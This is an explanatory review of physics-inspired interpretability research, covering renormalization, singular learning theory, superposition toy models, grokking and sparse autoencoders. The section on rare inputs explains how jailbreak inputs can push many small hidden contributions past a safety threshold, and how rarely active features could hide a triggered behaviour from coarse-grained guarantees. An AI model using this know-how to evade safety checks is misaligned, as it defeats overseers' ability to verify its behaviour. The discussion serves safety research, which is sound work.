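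Lin and colleagues offered a different explanation for the value of depth. Much real data comes from a sequence of simple steps, as when an animal's species determines its body shape, which helps determine how it looks in a photograph. A deep network can undo these steps one at a time. They also proved that skipping the intermediate steps can require far more neurons. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers with about 160 neurons, while a network with a single hidden layer needs 2³², or more than four billion.

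Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) compared one trained layer with one renormalization step on the Ising model and found important differences. *Logical Reasoning for Revealing the Critical Temperature through Deep Learning* (2019) pointed out that renormalization applies the same transformation at every step, whereas training optimizes each layer separately. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2023) still called the similarities in the two-dimensional Ising model compelling.

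### From resemblance to prediction

Renormalization is more useful when it predicts a number. Kenneth Wilson's version orders the parts of a system by scale and removes the finest first. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies this method to infinitely wide networks, whose kernel divides the possible functions into patterns of different strengths. Patterns too weak to learn from the available data correspond to the finest parts.

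In the simplest case, removing these patterns has the same effect on the others as adding noise to the training answers. The variance of the noise equals the total strength of the patterns removed, so a thousand patterns of strength 0.0001 act like noise with variance 0.1. The amount of data determines which patterns are too fine to matter, so the calculation has the definite scale that the Boltzmann machine mapping lacked. This simple result applies only to lazy networks. Corrections for more realistic networks make the added noise depend on the input.

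Other versions use different scales. In one, summarized by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, changing the spread of a network's random weights acts as renormalization, though so far there are only preliminary numerical results. The ideas have also helped physics. *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* describes a reversible network that speeds up simulations of the Ising model by learning to coarse-grain it.

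### Scale-aware interpretability

Renormalization appeals to interpretability researchers because it offers a principled way to decide what to ignore. *Fruit of Preterition*, a personal blog, describes interpretability as a search for the right "macro-variables" of a trained network, the equivalents of temperature and pressure in a gas. In *Opportunity Space* (March 2025), Lauren Greenspan proposed a research programme to find these variables, developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira at PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation.

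Greenspan's longer roadmap distinguishes two kinds of coarse-graining. In implicit renormalization, the network itself discards detail as it learns or processes an input. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, are the clearest example, because they determine the overall composition at high noise levels and the textures at low ones. In explicit renormalization, a researcher uses a tool to simplify the trained network for a human reader.

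The roadmap treats sparse autoencoders as an early explicit method. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. With a larger dictionary, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as a finer resolution separates details that a coarser one blurs. But the researcher chooses the dictionary's size, so the resulting level of detail may not match any division the model uses.

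*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) turned the programme into three requirements. A method should find the scales on which a network naturally organizes information, identify which features are relevant at each scale, and provide a guarantee, or at least a diagnostic, of when finer detail can safely be ignored.

The third requirement depends on a separation of scales, meaning that once the coarse variables are known, the fine ones can hardly affect the behaviour in question. Suppose a score for dangerous behaviour is the sum of a few large contributions and a hundred small ones, each at most 0.001 in size. Together the small ones can move the score by at most 0.1. If the large ones leave it more than 0.1 below the danger threshold, the model is safe whatever the small ones do, and nobody has to interpret them. Greenspan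 and colleagues want a bound of this form for real features and measures of behaviour.

Physicists can often justify such a bound because interactions are local and the scales are far apart. A bridge designer can ignore quantum mechanics because a bridge is more than ten orders of magnitude larger than an atom. By the roadmap's own account, neural networks have no comparable hierarchy. They also have no obvious equivalent of distance, so researchers have to discover which features count as neighbours before grouping them into blocks.

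The 2026 paper proposes building a toy model of renormalization first and a general tool for real models later, but reports no experiment of its own. It points to early work by its co-authors and others, including a method for identifying features from the neural tangent kernel and a possible natural scale based on how language models divide text into pieces. Ari Brill, a co-author and former astrophysicist, has published code that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy, so researchers could check a method's answers against that hierarchy. None of this work yet provides a safety guarantee for a large model.

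### The rare input

The main safety objection to coarse-graining is that it averages over details that may cause a failure. In the spin chain with K = 1, a spin between two upward neighbours points down 1.8% of the time. Removing that spin preserves the probabilities of the remaining spins but loses the direction in which it pointed. If a disaster happens only when that spin points down, we cannot tell from the shorter chain that it is about to happen.

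An attacker makes this worse. Suppose the danger score has 10,000 small contributions instead of a hundred, each still at most 0.001. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.1. The chance that they raise it by 1 or more is less than one in 10²², so it would never show up in ordinary testing. But an input that makes them all positive could raise the score by up to 10. People who try to jailbreak language models, or get around their safety training, search for such inputs, and sometimes a single odd sentence is enough.

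Language models add another difficulty because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next. A tiny change in the probabilities can change which word is selected, and all the text after it may then be different. A small bound on the error at one step therefore doesn't imply a small bound over a whole conversation.

Greenspan and colleagues want to bound the largest effect the discarded detail can have, including in rare and catastrophic cases, rather than trust averages. This answers the objection in principle, because a bound that held for every possible input would also cover the attacker's. In the example, the bound would be 10, which is large enough to show that the small contributions are not safe to ignore.

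The reply doesn't work in practice yet. Greenspan and colleagues describe a strict bound on every discarded component as the ideal, but the bound they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic and concerns how coarse and fine features vary together. Such a bound gives little assurance against an attacker who deliberately chooses an improbable input. Many of the proposed measures of relevance also depend on how much a feature varies over a dataset, so a feature that is almost always inactive in it will look irrelevant even if it triggers a hidden behaviour.

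A quantity can shrink under coarse-graining and still be needed to describe large-scale behavior. Some models of a magnet have a free energy of −rm²/2 + um⁴/4, where *m* is the magnetization and *r* and *u* are positive below the critical temperature. The free energy is lowest at m = √(r/u). In more than four dimensions, *u* shrinks under coarse-graining and so counts as irrelevant, but setting it to zero would make the magnetization infinite. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant, and Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features among the ways their approach could fail.

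They recommend choosing measures of behaviour that would expose these features. That is hard for the behaviours that matter most, since nobody has a reliable measure of deception, and the roadmap leaves open whether deception corresponds to anything natural inside a network. A more modest test could use artificial data with a known hierarchy. Researchers could train a small network on this data with a rare failure planted in it, have others coarse-grain the network without knowing the trigger, and check whether the resulting bound allows for the failure.

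## Singular learning theory and the geometry of solutions

Coarse-graining is a way to find details of a network that hardly matter. Some changes to the weights have no effect at all on what the network computes. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2000, measures how much freedom a solution's weights have to change in this way and uses it to predict which solutions learning will favor.

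### Weights that can move freely

In the two-weight network, where only the product *ab* matters, a curve of weight settings fits the data equally well. Large networks have the same freedom in each neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero, since doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

Other freedoms exist only at certain solutions. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A solution that leaves some neurons unused therefore has more freedom than one that uses them all. The amount of freedom reflects how the network solves its task.

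Standard statistics assumes that every setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best setting, like a bowl. As data accumulate, the plausible settings shrink to a bell-shaped distribution around the best one, and the curvature in each direction determines the distribution's width in that direction. Along a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the predicted width is infinite. Statisticians call a model with this problem singular.

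### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory measures volume instead of curvature. Suppose the loss is w². The weights with a loss below some small tolerance ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. In general, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as

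V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and 0 for a completely flat direction. The contributions of directions that don't interact add up, so a bowl with ten curved directions has λ = 5, and one with eight curved and two flat directions has λ = 4. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a local version that describes the region around a single solution. The paper also interprets it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

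### Fit against simplicity

A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability, instead of choosing one setting, and revises the probabilities as data arrive. After *n* data points, the probability of a setting with average loss *L* is proportional to e^(−nL) times its prior, the probability the learner gave it at the start. This is the magnet's Boltzmann distribution with *nL* as the energy and a temperature of 1.

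The learner's preference for a whole region of weights depends on the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total probability, up to a constant that all regions share. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum contribute little. The rest fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each has a factor of about e^(−nL), where L is now the minimum loss. Multiplying the two and taking minus the natural logarithm gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

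F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 5, so A fits better but B is simpler. At 1,000 data points, the free energy is 79.1 for A and 54.5 for B, so the learner strongly prefers B. At 10,000, the figures are 192.1 and 246.1, so it prefers A. The two tie when 0.01n = 5 log n, at about 4,170 data points. The switch is fairly abrupt. B is about 80 times as probable as A 500 data points before the tie, and the odds are reversed 500 data points after it.

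The theory also covers error on new data. If the learner averages the predictions of all plausible weights, its expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/*n* when the number of data points, *n*, is large. With λ = 10 and 1,000 data points, the excess is 0.01.

### Which parts are physics

The free energy comes from physics, and its two terms correspond to the magnet's. The term *nL* is the energy, and λ log n is minus the entropy, because it comes from the logarithm of a volume. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) extends the comparison to order parameters and susceptibilities, which measure how strongly a system responds to a small push. In three simple kinds of singular model, the susceptibilities peaked near changes in the model's structure.

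The proof of the formula, however, depends on algebraic geometry, because simple addition fails when flat directions cross. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and λ is ¼ where they cross. Crossings in real models are far more complicated. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can always simplify them so that the loss near each point looks like a product of powers, as it does in this example. Mathematicians can then calculate λ from the powers, which is why it is always a ratio of whole numbers.

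Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, applied the theory to deep learning and later to AI safety. He says in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that he trained as an algebraic geometer and did some work on the mathematics of string theory. The field takes its vocabulary and many of its measurements from physics, but mathematicians proved its central theorem.

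### Estimating λ by sampling

Researchers can estimate λ for a language model but can't calculate it exactly. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and update them repeatedly. Each update combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise. They average the loss over the weights sampled this way, subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply the difference by *n*/log *n*. If *n* is 10,000 and the average loss is 0.01 higher than at the start, the estimate is 10.9.

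Physicists would recognize this as a measurement of heat capacity. At temperature T, a spring whose energy is proportional to x² stores T/2 on average, and one whose energy is proportional to x⁴ stores T/4. The coefficients ½ and ¼ are the same as before. The sampling noise acts as a temperature of (log n)/n, so the estimate is the extra loss per unit of temperature.

The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true values. No such values are available for ordinary networks. In the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. Murfet told AXRP that for models like this, he trusts changes in λ more than its absolute value.

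### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the predicted switch on a tiny network that must represent six features in two dimensions. In one solution, the directions for five features form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth. In another, the directions for all six form a hexagon.

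| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, two weights and a bias (a constant that the network adds), and each contributes ½. According to the two-term free-energy formula, the learner should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 data points. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which favours the pentagon because its weights are smaller, and got 601. When they sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700, in good agreement with the corrected prediction.

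They then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ rose at each one, which is consistent with training also moving from simple solutions to more complex ones. But they never saw gradient descent jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. A Bayesian learner compares all regions at once, while gradient descent has to move from one to another, and a barrier of high loss may block its path. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker connection, that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they observed and were inconclusive for two.

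No theorem connects Bayesian learning to training by gradient descent. The formula depends on the number of data points, whereas training proceeds in steps, and the noise in gradient descent is not guaranteed to produce a Boltzmann distribution. Murfet acknowledged in the interview that moving from one to the other has no rigorous justification, and he did not expect a general proof soon. He argued that λ is still worth measuring because it describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, however the network reached those weights.

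### Stages in small transformers

Murfet and others proposed tracking λ throughout training and looking for new structures inside the network whenever λ changes, an approach they call developmental interpretability. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on a transformer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the λ curve briefly levelled off, and only then checked what the model had learned.

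| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases, and the use of word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous word |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier use of the current word and predict what followed it |

They found no notable change in a fifth and final stage. The loss curve shows little of this structure, so λ helped to locate it. Other training runs gave similar stages.

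A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It learned to do this between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps, λ fell, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Simpler measures of curvature did not show these stages clearly.

The falls in λ are hard to reconcile with the usual Bayesian account, in which complexity rises during learning, as it does in the theory of deep linear networks. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing. The word "drives" in their title implies causation, but they show only that λ and the model change at about the same time. They leave establishing a causal link to future work.

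### Predicting the effect of data

A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field. Physicists can also find it without applying a field, by measuring how much the magnetization fluctuates on its own. Since 2025, Timaeus, a research organisation built around singular learning theory, and its collaborators have applied the same principle to neural networks. The "field" is a small change in the training data, such as a little more computer code, and the response is the change in some measured property of one part of the network.

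The response can be calculated without retraining. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it depends on how strongly the measured property and the loss on the added data vary together (their covariance) as the weights fluctuate around their trained values. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced these measurements for language models in *Structural Inference* (2025). They found that a 3-million-weight transformer's responses to different kinds of text separated its induction heads from heads that handle common phrases.

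The same calculation can be applied to one training example at a time to estimate how much each example contributed to a given behaviour, which is called data attribution. A developer who knows the responses to all the examples can also work backwards from a desired change to find which examples to emphasize. *Patterning in Practice* uses this to remove biases from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The calculation assumes small changes and a Bayesian learner that stays near the current weights, so a developer still has to retrain the model to check the prediction.

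In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus compared AI to the early steam engine, which engineers built before they had the science to prevent disasters. He wants singular learning theory to help people choose what models learn during training and understand the models afterward.

### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of digits usually does well on new images. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points would probably do very badly on new points. The theory applies to all singular models, including polynomials whose coefficients are products of several weights, so something else has to explain the difference.

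His example was a machine with 15 weights that learns polynomials up to x⁴. He argued that it would be biased toward x⁴ over simpler curves through the same data, because x⁴ stays the same under more changes to the weights. A low λ would then correspond to a complicated function. He also objected that the theorems are about the limit of infinite data, where older theory already explains generalization, while the real puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. He called the λ/n result a "Bayesian sleight of hand" because it implies good performance only if the machine's built-in biases suit the problem.

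Murfet was not sure that the example worked as first stated, but he agreed that such a machine could exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function looks to us. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but agreed with Skalse that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on the kinds of data people care about.

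He also conceded that Skalse's criticism of how supporters had presented the theory was fair. He had met people who believed that it had solved the second puzzle. He thought the theory's value lay in understanding transitions and the emergence of structure, where Skalse also expected it to be useful.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought Skalse went too far in claiming that the theory leaves out how weights determine functions, because λ depends on that. He considered λ/n a satisfying result about Bayesian learning, but agreed that most deep learning researchers want to know about something else. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. A researcher can use λ to predict which of two solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer, but not to determine whether that solution is the better guess about the world.

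### Vaintrob's objection

Skalse considers Bayesian learning and gradient descent similar in practice, so the difference between them did not trouble him. Dmitry Vaintrob, who helped develop the renormalization programme at PIBBSS, thinks the theory can fail even for a perfect Bayesian learner. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that Watanabe's formula is correct when a network stays the same size and the data grow without limit. But real networks have so many weights that the formula may become accurate only with an enormous amount of data, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

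The formula also requires flat directions to be exactly flat. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², λ is strictly ½, because the w² term is larger when *w* is close enough to zero. But the w⁴ term is larger wherever the loss is above roughly 0.00000001, so the learner behaves as if λ were ¼ until it has about 100 million data points. The exact value is correct but not useful at realistic scale, where a measurement would give a different number.

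Vaintrob gives two examples from machine learning. For networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), a mean-field calculation of the free energy agrees with experiments. The leading term comes from the statistics of many neurons instead of from any one singular solution, and its coefficient need not be a ratio of whole numbers, whereas λ must be. His second example is the approximation of a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones. The table's components get gradually weaker, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that are practically zero. According to his calculation, which is only a sketch, treating the weak components as exactly zero, as a singular model would, gives the wrong free energy.

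He still admires Timaeus's experiments. Heat capacities and susceptibilities are meaningful for any thermodynamic system, whether or not singularities control it, so the measurements can be sound even where Watanabe's formula fails. He would like researchers to describe the measurements in physics terms and to treat singular learning theory as one model among several, much as physicists treat the harmonic oscillator.

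### Tests on larger models

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that by November 2026 researchers had applied λ estimates and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. Ji, Wang and Sun made the first comparison in a pretrained language model between this geometry and a circuit found by other means. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets correctly, and identified a circuit of 26 of its 144 components by switching parts of the network off. They then measured the loss around every component at 154 points in training.

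Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling method, under standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this outweighed the loss, so the estimate contained no information about the network. They instead rejected any sample that noticeably changed the predictions. At the end of training, the resulting estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effects of switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

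Within the region Ji and colleagues allowed, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03% of it. The curvatures ranged from large to small without a gap. As they lowered the sampling temperature to pick out weaker constraints, the count of constrained directions kept growing instead of settling on a definite λ. Vaintrob's argument would suggest this result, but they tested only one model on one artificial task.

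## Experiments on small models built to be understood

Ji, Wang and Sun had to find the components that close brackets in Pythia-1B before they could check their measurements, and they might have picked the wrong ones. Researchers who train a small network on invented data avoid this problem because they know in advance what there is to find. Physicists call such simplified systems toy models. The difficulty is showing that a large language model works the same way.

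### Two features in one dimension

Many neurons in real networks respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This would be explained by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so that they sometimes interfere with one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network simple enough to show when this happens. Most of the sixteen researchers worked at Anthropic, and several had trained as physicists.

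The network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, and each column is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The features are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time, just as a feature for music would be zero for most words in a text.

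In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Suppose each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and equals 1 when active. The network can store them with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Without a bias, it reconstructs them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Active features | h | Rebuilt values | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
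| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

Sharing gives an expected error of 2*p*². If the network stores only the first feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is active, so the expected error is *p*. Sharing is therefore better when *p* is below ½. At *p* = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, a fiftyfold difference.

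Sharing helps only because of the ReLU. Without it, the output would be (1, −1) when only the first feature is active, an error of 1. The expected error of sharing would be 2p, which is always worse than storing one feature.

The threshold of ½ depends on the biases and on the values features can take. With the same weights and the best biases, it falls to about 0.38, because a network that ignores a feature can then output that feature's average. Elhage and colleagues let active features take any value between 0 and 1. Without biases, the error is then p²/3 for sharing and p/3 for ignoring a feature, so sharing has the lower error for every *p* below 1. In all three versions, rarer features favour sharing.

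### The phase diagram

A phase diagram in physics shows whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. Elhage and colleagues drew one for networks with two features and one dimension, with sparsity on one axis and the importance of the second feature on the other. They trained ten networks at each point. The diagram has three regions, where the network represents only the first feature, only the second, or both in the same dimension.

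The calculation above gives a rough version of this diagram. If the second feature is *I* times as important as the first, the loss is *Ip* from ignoring the second, *p* from ignoring the first, and (1 + *I*)*p*² from sharing. Sharing has the lowest loss below *p* = 0.5 when the features are equally important, but only below about *p* = 0.09 when one is ten times as important as the other. The best solution changes abruptly at the boundary because the losses of two separate solutions cross there.

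With more dimensions, the features form shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Under some simplifying assumptions, finding the best arrangement becomes a version of the Thomson problem, in which electrons on a sphere push each other as far apart as possible. Chen and colleagues used this network's pentagons and hexagons to test learning coefficients, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a similar network to study why larger models have a lower loss.

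Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of the geometry was too elegant to occur outside their toy model. The sharing of dimensions among features is itself more plausible in large networks, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Addition on a clock face

Other experiments studied how a network learns a rule. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic with some entries missing. On one table, a network learned the entries it was shown within a thousand training steps but needed almost a million to get the missing ones right. The researchers called this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

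Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues, physicists at MIT, explained the delay that year in *Towards Understanding Grokking* with an effective theory, the physics term for a description that keeps a few variables and ignores the rest. Their network gives each number from 0 to 9 an adjustable position in space, adds the positions of two numbers, and passes the result to a decoder that outputs the sum. Suppose the network has been trained on 2 + 6 but not 3 + 5. If the ten positions are evenly spaced along a line, both pairs add up to the same point, so a decoder that outputs 8 for one must output 8 for the other.

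The theory keeps only the positions and treats training as a force that pulls pairs with equal sums together. The sums in the training data determine whether this force is enough to space the positions evenly along a line. Liu and colleagues calculated that the network needs about 40% of all possible sums, and their trained networks began to form the line at about that fraction. Grokking occurs when the decoder memorizes the answers faster than the positions line up. The theory explains why generalizing takes longer, but not what computation a trained transformer performs.

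Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked that out for one transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37. They found that the network turns each number *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/113. It then uses the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to get the angle w(a + b), and gives each candidate answer *c* a score of

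cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer scores 1, but with the smallest possible *w* the next number scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network used five values of *w*, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the smallest. Adding the five scores with equal weight gives a total of 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for the next number.

Removing these five frequencies destroyed the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm. Nanda and colleagues could therefore follow the algorithm during training. It began to form after about 1,400 steps, while performance on unseen sums was still poor. That performance jumped after about 9,400 steps, when training removed what the network had memorized. The algorithm had been developing gradually before the sudden improvement, which complicates the description of grokking as a phase transition.

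The physicist Andrey Gromov went further in *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023) by writing down weights that solve the problem. His network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. A neuron with suitable weights computes

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

Multiplying this out gives, among other terms, cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), which contains the sum. The output weight for each answer *c* is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). When φ₁ and φ₂ vary randomly across many neurons, the unwanted terms cancel on average, leaving cos(w(a + b − c)). Gromov found that ordinary gradient descent finds weights of this form without any penalty on their size. The formula gives both the algorithm and the weights, which makes this result more complete than most in interpretability.

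But Ziqian Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Jacob Andreas showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that fairly small changes to the transformer's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm, which averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. An explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another, even when both solve the same task perfectly.

### Belief states

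In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai, the physicist Paul Riechers and colleagues made a prediction before they looked at a trained network, whereas the researchers in the earlier cases looked first and then explained what they found. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Their theory, computational mechanics, comes from physicists who studied how much an observer must remember about a process to predict it.

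A machine has three hidden states, A, B and C, and prints one letter at a time. In state A it prints "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" and "c" with probability 0.1 each, and the other two states favour their own letters in the same way. After each letter, it stays in its state with probability 0.9, and it moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Before the machine prints anything, an observer gives each state a probability of ⅓. If the machine prints "a", the observer applies Bayes's rule, allows for the possible move, and gets 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135 for A, B and C. If "b" follows, the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.52 and 0.11.

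The observer's three probabilities add up to 1, so each sequence of letters leads to a point in a triangle. For a machine of this kind, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. A network that predicts the next letter as well as possible has to distinguish these points, and Shai and colleagues predicted that the triangle would appear in its activations. They trained a small transformer on the letters alone and fitted a linear map from its activations to the observer's probabilities. The mapped activations formed the fractal, which became sharper during training.

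An experiment with a second machine ruled out the simpler explanation that the transformer's activations represent only the probabilities for the next letter. Some of this machine's belief states give the same probabilities for the next letter and differ only in their probabilities for later letters, yet the activations for these states were still different.

Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, asked in 2025 how a transformer can do this, since an observer updates beliefs one letter at a time but an attention layer processes all earlier letters in parallel. They adapted the equations to this restriction and predicted the attention pattern and the distorted fractal that a single layer should produce. Trained networks matched both predictions. Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai found a similar result for processes that have a compact description only in the mathematics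 of quantum theory, and the networks represented that compact description.

These are unusually strong tests, because the theory predicted a complicated shape before anyone looked for it. Finding the shape with a linear map doesn't prove that the network uses it, although the work on attention makes that more likely. The method is much harder to apply to a commercial language model, because nobody knows the hidden machine that generates ordinary text, so there is no predicted shape to look for.

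### Invented biographies

The "physics" in Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's series *Physics of Language Models* refers more to its method of controlled experiments on idealized data than to equations from physics. In one part, published in 2023, he and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a language model on biographies of all these people, taught it to answer questions about half of them, and then asked it about the other half.

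When each person had a single biography, the model answered about 10% of these questions correctly, even though it could recite the biographies. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, it answered about 97% correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the model stored the facts. With varied biographies, a linear probe could read a person's university from the activations at the person's name. With a single biography, the university was available only after the model had processed the preceding sentences.

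Nobody could have isolated the effect of varied wording using text from the internet, because a fact that appears there in many wordings usually also appears more often and concerns someone better known. The experiment suggests that developers should rewrite important documents in several ways before training on them, but it doesn't show how many versions a much larger model would need.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

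The toy model of superposition has had the largest influence on work with real models. If a language model stores sparse features as overlapping directions, known mathematics for sparse signals should be able to separate them again. Sparse autoencoders try to do this. They turn the model's activations, x, into a much longer list, f, and rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the biases *c* and *d* to reduce |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term measures the error in rebuilding x, and the second keeps most of the entries in f at zero. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one feature.

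Anthropic tried this in 2023 on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. The method clearly finds directions that mean something and affect the model's behaviour.

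However, the rebuilt activations leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's version reduces a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had reported the rise in loss on an ordinary scale, which hid the size of the damage. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last. Tracing a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers, and their errors could add up.

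The features also did poorly as tools. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites AxBench, which tests methods for finding and controlling concepts in language models. Sparse autoencoders did worse on it than simple baselines. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team found that a linear probe trained on labelled examples detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and made autoencoders a lower priority. Training such a probe requires labelled examples of the concept, so autoencoders may still help to discover concepts nobody thought to label.

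In the December 2026 update on Anthropic's priorities, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable.

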